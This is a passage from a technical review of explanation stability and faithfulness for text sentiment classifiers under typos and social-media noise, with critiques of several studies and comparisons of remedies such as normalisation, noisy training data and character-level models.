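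When several words tie for the highest importance, the rule breaks the tie in a fixed way, such as by picking the leftmost. Suppose a very confident model gives a text a probability that rounds to 1.00 at the available precision, whichever word is removed. Every word then has an importance of zero, so the rule picks the first word both before and after a typo, and the tester records a stable explanation when there is no explanation. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) warns against such fixed rules because they inflate similarity scores. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many ties occurred, so the effect could be negligible or could account for much of the LLMs' advantage. Ties could also contribute to the larger LLMs' lower flip rates if those models are more confident.

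The study lists its encoders as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base from the Hugging Face model library, but it describes no fine-tuning and gives no accuracy for any model. The basic versions of these encoders come without a trained sentiment classifier. Loading one for classification adds a final layer with random weights, which often gives almost every text the same label. Deleting a word then changes the probabilities by tiny amounts unrelated to sentiment, so the word ranked most important is close to arbitrary.

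The label consistency that Zhang and colleagues report suggests that they may not have fine-tuned their encoders. RoBERTa scored 1.000 on all three datasets, which means that at most one label changed in each set of 3,600 edited texts, even though some edits removed a fifth of the words. In comparison, the fine-tuned RoBERTa that Atmakuri and colleagues tested changed its label for 4.3 per cent of sentences after misspellings, and the one in CheckList changed its label for 3.8 per cent of tweets after a single swap. Zhang and colleagues may have fine-tuned their encoders without mentioning it, but until they confirm this, the encoder flip rates are weak evidence about the fine-tuned models that people use.

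Even the smallest LLM has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size. Llama's flip rate fell from 0.150 at 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion, so size may well matter. Including a large encoder or a very small LLM would have made the comparison fairer.

There are also questions about the edits. The highest setting altered one character in five, far more than most people mistype. At the lowest setting, the software rounded down the number of words to change, so the word-level edits left texts of fewer than 20 words untouched. Translation into German and back, together with synonyms, produced flip rates of only 2 to 3 per cent for both kinds of model. Such low rates suggest that many texts came back nearly unchanged, since these edits can reword a whole sentence.

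The confidence intervals are too narrow, though this alone doesn't undermine the main result. For BERT on full film reviews, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.574 to 0.607, about the width expected for 3,600 independent cases. But the cases aren't independent, because they are 18 versions of each of 200 reviews. If all the versions of a review flipped together, the margin of error would be about 0.07 on either side, still much smaller than the gap between BERT and the LLMs.

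A check with LIME on 180 BERT cases gave a flip rate of 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability comes from the encoder. But both methods explained the same BERT model, so the check can't rule out a missing fine-tuning step as the cause. LIME's explanations also vary on unchanged text, which would raise its flip rate anyway.

None of the texts in this comparison came from social media, and a third of them were news items with topic labels. A more convincing repeat would use tweets and an encoder whose accuracy on them is known, such as Cardiff NLP's. It would match each word to its counterpart after the edit, measure importance in margins so that confident predictions produce fewer ties, and report the remaining ties separately. It could also test exclamation marks, stretched words and hashtags one at a time. Marjanović and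 colleagues came closest to this. Their synonym software also replaced punctuation marks, links and user names with others of the same kind, but they did not report those replacements separately.

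## What an unstable explanation does and does not show

If an edit changes which words the classifier uses, a faithful explanation method has to highlight a different word. Researchers often treat a high top-word flip rate as evidence that an explanation method is unreliable, but that conclusion assumes that the classifier used the same words before and after the edit.

### The argument against unstable explanations

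Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, examined how researchers test faithfulness and found three assumptions behind the tests. One of them, the *prediction assumption*, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. "Reasoning" here means which parts of the input the model used and how it combined them. The argument then has four steps:

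1. The original and edited posts are similar, and the model gives both the same label.
2. By the prediction assumption, the model reached the two labels by similar reasoning.
3. Faithful explanations reflect the reasoning, so faithful explanations of the two posts would be similar.
4. The explanations differ, so at least one of them is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that comparing explanations between similar posts works better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one suitable pair is enough for a disproof, while a proof would need a very large number of inputs. They describe the assumption behind this test without defending it, and they add that stability is hard to measure on text because text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A one-letter typo, for example, can replace one token with three.

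*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that stable explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. Stability alone isn't enough, since a program that highlighted the first word of every post would be almost perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the sentiment model.

Trust is another argument for stable explanations. Sakib and colleagues note that people expect similar cases to have similar reasons and find it hard to trust a model whose explanations change drastically. This is a good reason to want stable explanations in a product, but it has no bearing on whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show how far usefulness and faithfulness can differ. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted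 punctuation would look odd and make them cautious, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's decision.

### The model may have used different words

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject the second step, arguing that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning. Even a model that picked between two labels at random would give two versions of a post the same label half the time. They also trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then removed the questions. The model kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time, although a person would consider the question essential.

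The main experiment looked for sentences where the label stayed the same but the reasoning changed. It used a two-part classifier to detect the change, because the reliability of attribution methods was the point in dispute. The first part selects about 20 per cent of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second predicts the sentiment from those words alone, so the selection shows which words reached the second part.

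Ju and colleagues then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They counted a synonym and the original as the same word.

| Share of words replaced | Average overlap of the two selections (F1) | Sentences with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

Two random selections of 4 words from a 20-word sentence would have an average overlap of 0.20, and they would have no word in common 38 per cent of the time. With a fifth of the words replaced, the search could therefore make the explanations' selections about as different as two random ones.

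This is good evidence that a classifier can keep its label while using different words. It doesn't show how often ordinary typos have this effect, because the search was for the worst case. The first part of this classifier also processes the whole sentence before selecting words to pass on, so it could determine the sentiment itself and select any word that signals the answer. A different selection therefore might not mean that the label has a different basis. An ordinary encoder can use every word at once and may change less abruptly.

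*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) traces unstable explanations to the model's reasoning rather than the attribution method, as do Ju and colleagues and Tang and colleagues. It acknowledges that its evidence is empirical and that the link between stability and faithfulness still needs a theoretical basis.

If a defender of an explanation method could always reply that the model's computation had changed, no amount of instability would count against the method. Repeating the explanation on unchanged text rules out that reply. The same weights applied to the same text give the same computation, so any difference must come from the explanation method. Burger and colleagues repeated LIME on unchanged text, so their results are stronger evidence against LIME than any comparison between a post and its edited version.

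### When only the prediction or only the explanation changes

Suppose a two-label model classifies four posts, each with one typo. The attributions explain the positive logit minus the negative logit, so they keep their meaning if the predicted label changes. The top word is the one with the largest absolute attribution.

| Post | Typo | Label | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love the new camera" | "camrea" | stays positive | stays "love" |
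| "great phone, love it" | "phnoe" | stays positive | "great" → "love" |
| "decent screen, weak battery" | "scren" | positive → negative | stays "weak" |
| "not bad at all" | "nto" | positive → negative | "not" → "bad" |

In the camera post, the label and the explanation are both stable, as they should be after a typo in "camera". But a method that always highlighted "love" would give the same result, so the tester should delete "love" and check how far the margin falls. If it falls from 2.4 to 0.3, the model relied on "love". If it falls only to 2.3, the explanation is doubtful, unless the model can use another word, such as "new", instead. Deleting both words would test that.

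Under the argument from stability, the result for the phone post is a failure of the explanation method. To check this, the tester should first repeat LIME on the original post. If "love" ranks first in four of ten repeats, a switch to "love" after the typo is very weak evidence that the typo changed the ranking. If "great" ranks first every time, the tester should delete each word in turn from both versions and compare how far the margin falls. The table shows two possible outcomes.

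| Word deleted | Original post | Edited post, if the model changed | Edited post, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| love | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

If the falls for the edited post are 0.4 and 1.6, the model now depends mainly on "love", and the change in LIME's explanation is correct. The fault is in the classifier, because a typo in "phone" shouldn't affect which feeling word it uses. If the falls are still 1.5 and 0.5, the model depends on the same word as before, and LIME caused the change in the explanation.

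Retraining the classifier with different random seeds shows how general the fault is. If most of ten retrained models make the same switch, the cause is probably the training data or the tokenizer. If only one does, the switch is probably due to chance in that training run. Retraining doesn't show whether any of the explanations is faithful.

In the screen post, the label changed but the explanation didn't. Whether the explanation missed something depends mostly on how far the margin, the positive logit minus the negative logit, moved. If it went from 0.1 to −0.1, "decent" and "weak" almost cancelled out both times, and a faithful explanation should hardly change. If it went from 2.0 to −2.0, the model's output changed substantially, and the obvious check is to delete "scren". If the margin then returns to about 2.0, the typo caused the swing and should have had a high score.

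In the negation post, the model probably failed to recognise "nto" and so treated the post as "bad at all". The explanation is unstable, but it appears to be faithful and helps show why the prediction went wrong. The tester can check this by deleting "not" from the original post. If the label becomes negative and "bad" becomes the top word, the typo has the same effect as removing the negation. The tester still needs to rerun the explanation method on unchanged text, because a noisy method could also have switched to "bad" by chance.

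Across many posts, labels and explanations should become unstable together. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues that applies this idea to models that write an explanation along with each label. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the input and checked whether labels and explanations became unstable at the same noise levels. They considered this agreement necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It is better to compare attributions with shifts in margin than with labels.

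### Deletion is not a neutral test

Deleting the words an explanation cites does not settle whether the explanation is right because, as Ju and colleagues point out, the deletion test is itself an attribution method. When it deletes a single word, it is the same calculation as leave-one-out. Using it to check leave-one-out therefore repeats the calculation, and using it to check LIME measures how well LIME agrees with leave-one-out.

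Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem on film-review sentences with three attribution methods: leave-one-out; input marginalisation, which replaces a word with likely alternatives; and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by blanking out all the others. A higher score is better in every row.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
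| Replace them with likely words | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Blank out the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method ranked first in the test that most resembled it. For the phone post, a tester should therefore replace "great" and "love" with neutral words as well as deleting them, and blame LIME only if both tests agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on assumptions, and different tests can give different results.

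### Instability as a warning about the model

Marjanović and colleagues argue that an unstable explanation can be useful because it may reveal a problem with the model. If a small edit changes the explanation a lot, the post may be close to the decision boundary. This could help when the model's confidence is misleading, as it was when leetspeak lowered BERT's accuracy but barely raised its uncertainty.

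Some of the study's results support this view. The kinds of noise that disturbed the explanations most also tended to reduce accuracy the most, and explanations were less stable on the hate-speech posts, where the models were less accurate. The study used gradient methods instead of LIME so that any instability would come from the model and not from LIME's approximation. SmoothGrad was often steady under noise, but its results didn't show which kinds of noise each model handled badly, so smoothing an explanation may also remove the instability that would reveal a model's weaknesses.

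These are patterns across kinds of noise and datasets, so they don't show that a post with an unstable explanation is more likely to have the wrong label. Using instability to warn that a label is about to flip could also produce many false alarms. When Atmakuri and colleagues misspelled the most important words, the explanation changed substantially in 88 per cent of sentences, and the label changed in 4.3 per cent. Even if every changed label was in a sentence with a changed explanation, only about 5 per cent of the alarms would have been correct.

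A team could use its own labelled posts to test whether the model is less accurate when its explanations are unstable. It should compare posts with similar margins, because the margin takes much less compute and may already indicate the same likely errors.

### Is instability built into after-the-fact explanation?

Leonelli (2026) takes a stronger view in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. Post-hoc explanations are computed by a separate procedure after the model has made its prediction. Leonelli argues that better methods could not fix their instability, because it comes from using a simple model to approximate a complex one. In settings such as benefit decisions, Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. Leonelli instead proposes a Bayesian network, a map of variables and the probabilities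 linking them, which experts would specify before the system makes any decisions. This is a position paper and does not measure how stable the alternative would be.

The argument applies best to LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one. Leave-one-out uses the complex model's own scores on shortened posts, with no approximating model. Simplifying alone also doesn't make an explanation unstable. The program that highlights the first word of every post discards nearly all the information about the model, yet it is extremely stable.

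Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so will misrepresent it for some inputs. Since researchers can find such counterexamples for any method, Jacovi and Goldberg want them to measure *how* faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. A method might be good enough for short posts with one clear feeling word but too unreliable for posts with mixed feelings.

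In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept that post-hoc methods can succeed but argue that ordinary training does not guarantee it. They note that deletion produces unnatural texts and that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

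### The same training data, different explanations

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested how much explanations vary between similarly accurate models. They fine-tuned 200 encoders on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed. The seed determined the order of the training texts, which neurons were switched off at each training step, and the starting weights of the final layer. They kept models with similar accuracy and used only texts that all of these models labelled the same way.

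The study explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network until it reaches the words. The method involves no random sampling, so any variation in the word scores comes from differences between the models. To measure stability, the study correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models, then averaged these correlations over all the models.

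The first task used 10,000 ten-word sentences. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and those in the other had "James" in the same place. Across 100 models, the explanations were almost perfectly stable and highlighted the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" was the only sign of the second class. The method can't highlight a missing word, and it tended to give the highest scores to words at the start and end of the sentence and near the replaced word. Stability in this class fell to about 0.7, so the models' explanations still agreed fairly well even though none could show the real reason for the label, which is clear evidence that a stable explanation can be uninformative.

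A value of 0.7 also overstates how well any two models agree, because averaging 99 explanations cancels out most of their individual differences. If those differences are independent, the explanations from two single models would have a correlation of only about 0.49 (0.7²).

In sentiment analysis, a neutral label often depends on the absence of words that express feeling. Explanations of neutral predictions may therefore vary more between training runs than explanations of positive or negative ones. Loncour and colleagues did not test sentiment analysis, but this possibility is a good reason to report how stable explanations are for each label separately.

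They also compared two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. Of all the factors they studied, the task affected stability the most. They suspect the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference. But the press articles were also more than twice as long, in a different language, and classified by a different encoder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

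These results bear on another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But the method gave nearly identical explanations when a single name separated the classes, so it seems to add little variation of its own. When a task has many clues, equally accurate models have probably learned to rely on different ones. The method could also be less precise when the evidence is spread over many words. Loncour and colleagues leave the link with faithfulness open.

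If a company retrains its sentiment model every month, the word an explanation highlights in a post could change after an update even if no label does. An explanation therefore applies only to the version of the model that produced it, and any record of it should include that version.

### Reasons that language models state

A prompted language model can give reasons along with its label. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, warn that such reasons are often plausible but may be unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. They found that fine-tuning can teach a model to predict how removing part of an input would change an answer. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it. A user who asks a chatbot for its reasons doesn't benefit from this training.

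A factor can be a reason for a model's answer in two senses. It is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer, and *sufficient* if keeping it and removing everything else would preserve the answer. For the post "thanks the new app update is great", a model might return a positive label when given only "thanks" or only "great". Each word would then be sufficient, but neither would be necessary, since the other would still support the positive label. A tester who only deleted words one at a time would wrongly conclude that both stated reasons were false.

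In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested stated reasons in both senses. They gave models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families two invented tasks, with 100 cases in each. In the first, the model matched a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the second, it rated how risky a user's prompt was from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice.

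The model gave its answer and ranked the three factors that had influenced it most, using names from a fixed list. Pawar and colleagues then changed or removed one factor at a time and ran the model three times. The necessity score is the share of runs in which the answer changed. For the sufficiency score, they kept the factor, hid the others, and calculated the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

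| Measure | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Answers that omitted a more necessary factor | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Answers that omitted a more sufficient factor | 58.1% | 8.9% |

An answer counts as omitting a factor if an unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones. The stated reasons are much better than guesses. Three factors picked at random from 18 would be the strongest three once in 816 attempts on average, so random answers would omit a stronger factor almost every time if no scores were tied. But the three stated factors are often not the three strongest. The risk task has lower omission rates partly because a prompt with four risky passages leaves only one unnamed.

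The omission rates are rough because each factor had only three runs, so its score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Ties are therefore likely and don't count as omissions, but one unusual answer can turn a tie into an omission. Four of the eight "models" in the averages are also GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning reduced GPT-5.4's omission of more sufficient factors from 76 to 40 per cent in the adviser task and from 25 to 3 per cent in the risk task. It did not consistently improve the order of the factors that the model named.

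Pawar and colleagues also asked the models for reasons more than once on the same input. When the models could use their own words, the wording across the three ranked positions changed 93 per cent of the time in the adviser task and 86 per cent in the risk task. Some of this was only paraphrase, but with the fixed list of names, about 24 per cent of positions still changed in each task. Someone who found that a typo changed a quarter of a sentiment model's stated reasons would therefore need to measure how many change without a typo.

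Pawar and colleagues warn that a consistently repeated explanation isn't necessarily correct. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that failing a faithfulness check is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. The study used six prompt patterns for this reason. It still treats failure on even one as a serious problem, because ordinary users may accept the first explanation they receive.

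### What one noisy post can show

A single post can support a claim about one measurement or disprove a general rule. For example, if an encoder always gives the same score for the same text, and adding a user name to one post flips its label, then the encoder doesn't always ignore user names. Claims about how often something happens, or why, need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
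| Deleting "great" lowers this model's margin by 1.5 on this post | One post, run with and without the word |
| LIME can change its top word when the text stays the same | One post, explained repeatedly |
| The model relied on "great" in this post | One post, with "great" deleted, replaced, and removed along with other feeling words |
| Typos often change this model's explanations | Many posts, several typos in each, and repeat runs on the unedited posts |
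| The explanation method causes most of that instability | The same, plus tests of whether the model depends on different words after the edit |
| This kind of encoder has unstable explanations | Many posts and edits, on several retrained models |
| Unstable explanations reveal wrong labels | Many posts with correct labels, compared at similar margins |

A test that finds no changes is stronger evidence when it covers more posts. If the top word stays the same in all of 30 randomly chosen posts, each with one typo, such typos could still change the top word in nearly 10 per cent of posts overall (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). With 300 posts and no changes, that limit falls to about 1 per cent. Testing 300 typos in a single post would not give the same assurance, because every result could depend on the same strong feeling word.

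## Making predictions and explanations steadier

A model that labels every post neutral never changes its label after an edit. A lower flip rate is therefore an improvement only if the model is as accurate as before and still responds to edits that change a post's sentiment.

### Normalising the text

The easiest remedy is to rewrite each post in a more standard form before tokenization, without changing the model. If the software turns "thakns" into "thanks", the model receives the same input for both spellings, so its prediction can't change. This works only for edits that the software recognises, and it can introduce mistakes, for example by changing "gret" to "greet" instead of "great".

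*BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) compared light and heavy normalisation on tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The light version replaced user names and links with placeholders, and replaced emoji with words. The heavy version also used dictionaries to replace non-standard words. The table gives macro-averaged recall over five training runs.

| Model | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
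| RoBERTa-base | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| XLM-R-base (multilingual) | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| XLM-R-large (multilingual) | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| BERTweet (trained on tweets) | 73.2 | 72.8 |

The dictionaries changed recall by at most 0.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that normalising tweets loses information. But accuracy rose slightly for three of the five models, so the gains and losses may have balanced out. They did not measure flip rates, and the dictionaries could have made predictions steadier without making them more accurate.

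Older networks may benefit more from normalisation. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and got its best sentiment scores with normalised tweets, even though normalising also removed potentially useful surface features.

*Is text preprocessing still worth the time?* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It tests lowercasing, stop-word removal and stemming (cutting words down to a stem) in 16 combinations and orders, including no preprocessing. The table shows accuracy in per cent on film reviews for seven of the paper's nine models.

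| Model | No preprocessing | Best option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88.4 | 88.5 | 79.8 |
| XLNet | 88.5 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| ELECTRA | 88.8 | 89.5 | 81.8 |
| Convolutional network | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Support vector machine | 83.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 |
| Logistic regression | 79.8 | 83.3 | 77.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 76.7 | 78.9 | 72.5 |

The first three models are pretrained transformers. The best option raised their scores by at most 0.7 points, and some of that gain could be luck, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of 16 options. A bad option could lower their scores a lot. Two of the simpler models gained 2 to 3.5 points. Every model's worst option on these reviews involved stemming, which produces word forms that are rare in a pretrained model's training data.

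The study's headline claim that preprocessing can change accuracy by up to 25 per cent comes from XLNet's median accuracy of 64.5 per cent. But XLNet's five training runs differed from that median by as much as 18 points, and the same three steps in another order gave 82.0 per cent. Some of the runs probably failed for reasons unrelated to preprocessing. None of the four datasets is labelled for the sentiment of single tweets, and the experiments left out spelling correction and exclamation marks. The experiments still support preparing posts for a pretrained encoder in the same way as the text it was trained on, and doing little else.

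Normalisation does the most harm when it removes emphasis. *Towards robust word embeddings for noisy texts* (2019) gives the example of turning "nooooo" into "no". *Adapting Sequence to Sequence models for Text Normalization in Social Media* (2019) trained a normaliser to undo artificial errors, including words with the last letter repeated up to six times, so it treats "yessss" as a misspelling of "yes".

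A safer rule shortens every run of three or more identical letters to exactly three. "Gooood" and "goooooood" then both become "goood", which is still different from "good". The same rule works for exclamation marks. Another method that Siino and colleagues list replaces "!!!" with the tag "multiExclamation", but this tag is absent from a pretrained encoder's original training data, so the encoder would have to learn its meaning during fine-tuning.

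### Training on noisy copies

A team that fine-tunes its own model can add edited copies of the training posts and give each copy the original's label. The model learns that the pieces of "thakns" predict the same label as "thanks". Training takes longer, but running the model takes no more computation. Aluguvelly's informal copies, which repaired most of the damage from slang fillers, enlarged one training set from 550,000 to 825,000 examples.

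Noisy copies seem to be most useful during fine-tuning. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) tested BERT on requests to a dialogue system, where the model identifies what the user wants and picks out details such as dates. Further pretraining on text with 5 per cent misspellings raised the F1 score for details by an average of 0.3 points, while noisy copies during fine-tuning raised it by 6.1. The copies raised accuracy in identifying what the user wants by only 0.5 points. That task assigns one label to a whole text, as sentiment analysis does, so a sentiment model may also gain little.

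Copies with one type of noise also helped the dialogue model handle other types, but this has limits. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that random character edits prepared a translation model for real spelling mistakes but not for non-standard social-media text. Spelling mistakes may be only a small part of what makes such text unusual. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, report that models with very different designs get worse at nearly the same rate when words are missing, but at different rates when characters change. They propose training on noise at the scale where a model needs to be robust. A team should therefore copy the noise on its own platform, including links and strings of hashtags, instead of relying on random typos.

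Extra copies can also raise accuracy by enlarging a small dataset. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) reports gains of more than 8 points from two methods: translating texts into another language and back, and making simple word edits with Easy Data Augmentation. These gains don't show that predictions became steadier. The word edits include random deletion, which can remove "not" and leave a negative sentence with a positive label.

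Noisy copies can also teach a model to ignore emphasis. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) trained a model to detect polarising posts, and added all-lowercase and all-uppercase copies to the training data so that the model would depend more on meaning than on appearance. The same copies would teach a model that measures sentiment intensity to treat "GOOD" and "good" as equally strong.

Suppose a typo lowers the margin by 0.6 on average and capitals raise it by 0.5 before training on such copies, and both effects shrink to 0.1 afterwards. The flip rate falls, but the model has lost most of its response to capitals. Testing only typos would not reveal this, so the tester should repeat the directional tests after training. Leaving emphasis out of the copies, or having people relabel the emphasised ones, makes this loss less likely.

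### Pretraining on social-media text

Pretraining on tweets gives a model more exposure to abbreviations and hashtags. BERTweet has the same design as RoBERTa-base but was pretrained on 850 million tweets. In the comparison of light and heavy normalisation, its recall with light normalisation was 1.6 points higher than RoBERTa-base's and 0.7 points higher than that of the much larger RoBERTa-large. Its F1 score for detecting irony was 74.6, compared with 71.0 for RoBERTa-base.

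Training the model took about four weeks on eight graphics processors, but anyone can now download it. Users have to clean their own text the same way, because the model was trained on tweets with emoji converted to words and links replaced by a placeholder. The training data excluded tweets with fewer than 10 words and ended in March 2020, so the model may handle very short posts and newer slang less well.

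These scores measure accuracy on unedited tweets. Dogan and colleagues' heavier edits hurt Twitter-RoBERTa nearly as much as BERT, so training on tweets may offer little protection against typos. A popular abbreviation appears thousands of times in a large collection of tweets, but a particular misspelling may appear only once or not at all.

### Models that read characters, bytes or pixels

Changing the units a model reads deals with typos more directly. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that split words into smaller pieces, which divide the correct and misspelled versions of a word more consistently. A model that reads single characters or bytes avoids inconsistent splitting, since most typos change only one or two of its units.

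The disadvantage of character-level models is that their inputs are longer. A 100-character post that a tokenizer would split into 25 tokens becomes 100 units, four times as many. Attention compares every unit with every other, so it makes 16 times as many comparisons. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), character-level models can match or outperform token-based ones trained on the same data, but they need far more computation. The paper's method adds spelling information to each token's vector without lengthening the input.

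Pixel-based models turn the text into an image and read it in small patches. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT on film-review sentiment. At a typo rate of 40 per cent, BERT's input became 29.8 per cent longer, while PIXEL's became about 1 per cent shorter. Relative to clean text, BERT's accuracy fell by 20.4 per cent and PIXEL's by 3.5 per cent.

These losses are relative to each model's accuracy on clean text, so they don't show which model is more accurate. If BERT got 93 per cent right on clean text, it would get 74 per cent right after the typos. PIXEL would do better on the noisy text only if it got more than about 77 per cent right on clean text. On a platform with few typos, a pixel model that was less accurate on clean text could make more mistakes overall, even though its predictions were steadier.

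### Larger models

Switching to a larger model needs no new training, but it reduced the losses from typos unevenly across the Gemma and Qwen families that Zhao and colleagues tested. In their third family, OLMo, the relative loss at the 10 per cent setting fell from 9.5 per cent for the smallest model to 4.3 per cent for the largest. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores, but typos often lowered those scores by as much as before, or more.

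A repaired small model can also outperform a larger one. With both of Aluguvelly's repairs, an encoder with 14 million parameters beat GPT-4o-mini on every informal version of one inference dataset. Larger models had much lower top-word flip rates in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but doubts about the encoders used there make this a weak reason to switch to a larger model. A commercial model's results also vary somewhat between runs, and users pay for every post and several times more if they want explanations.

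### Training for robustness and better explanations together

Because a steady explanation can still be unfaithful, a remedy for unstable explanations has to pass tests of both. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tested the effect of their training method, REGEX, on faithfulness as well as on stability. It adds three terms to the usual training loss:

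L = λ₁L_classify + λ₂L_gradient + λ₃L_adversarial + λ₄L_explanation

The weights λ set the importance of each term. The gradient term penalises a model whose error changes sharply when the word vectors change slightly. For the adversarial term, the software searches for the small change to the vectors that most affects the output, and trains the model to resist it. The explanation term uses integrated gradients to find the least important tokens and hides some of them. It then trains the model's attention, the weights used to combine tokens, to match the attributions both with and without those tokens.

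Two deletion tests measured faithfulness. *Sufficiency* is high if the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted words remain. *Comprehensiveness* is high if removing those words lowers the probability of the prediction. The table compares integrated gradients with randomly chosen words.

| Test | Ordinary training, random words | Ordinary training, integrated gradients | REGEX, random words | REGEX, integrated gradients |
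|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, film-review sentences | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Comprehensiveness, film-review sentences | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Comprehensiveness, Amazon pantry reviews | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On film-review sentences, words chosen by integrated gradients barely beat random words in the sufficiency test after ordinary training, but led by 0.19 after REGEX training. On the pantry reviews, both comprehensiveness and the lead over random words fell. The paper's abstract claims improvements "in all settings", but only most of its results improved.

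REGEX's explanation term trains the model on texts with unimportant tokens hidden. This resembles the sufficiency test and could inflate the model's score, but it can't explain most of the gain. Scores fell only slightly when Li and colleagues removed the term, and much more when they removed the gradient and adversarial terms. With DeepLift, another attribution method, sufficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.64 without the explanation term and to 0.42 without the other two.

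The stability test compared models that started from different random weights. Across the six pairs of models, the average Jaccard overlap between their top quarter of words rose from 0.36 to 0.49. The test did not compare explanations before and after a typo. The adversarial term covers only small changes to existing vectors, whereas a typo can replace one token with three. REGEX looks promising for edited posts, but a team would have to test it on them.

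Training takes 2.1 times as long, but running the model takes no longer. The F1 score changed little, from 90.1 to 89.7 on film-review sentences and from 91.1 to 91.3 on full reviews.

### Averaging over several versions

Averaging works with any model that returns scores, including one that the team can't retrain. The software makes several harmless variants of a post, runs the model on each, and averages the margins. A single typo then has less influence on the result.

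Suppose a two-label model gives five versions of a post these margins for "positive" minus "negative":

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The mean is positive, but it corresponds to a probability of only 0.58, and version 3 gets a negative label. The system should label the post positive and report low confidence. If it had run only version 3, it would have labelled the post negative with no sign of the disagreement.

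Averaging the margins and taking a majority vote can give different labels. Four margins of 0.2 and one of −1.5 have a mean of −0.14, so the average gives a negative label although four of the five versions are positive. The team should choose between the two rules before testing.

Averaging removes less variation than it might seem to, because the versions share most of their words. If the margins of single versions have a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between versions is ρ, the standard deviation of the mean of n versions is

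σ √[ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n ]

Averaging a model's scores over five versions of a post reduces the standard deviation of the score by 55 per cent if the scores vary independently. If their correlation is 0.5, five versions reduce it by only 23 per cent, and 100 versions by only 29 per cent. If the model has learned a shortcut from #monday and every version contains that hashtag, averaging does not remove the resulting error.

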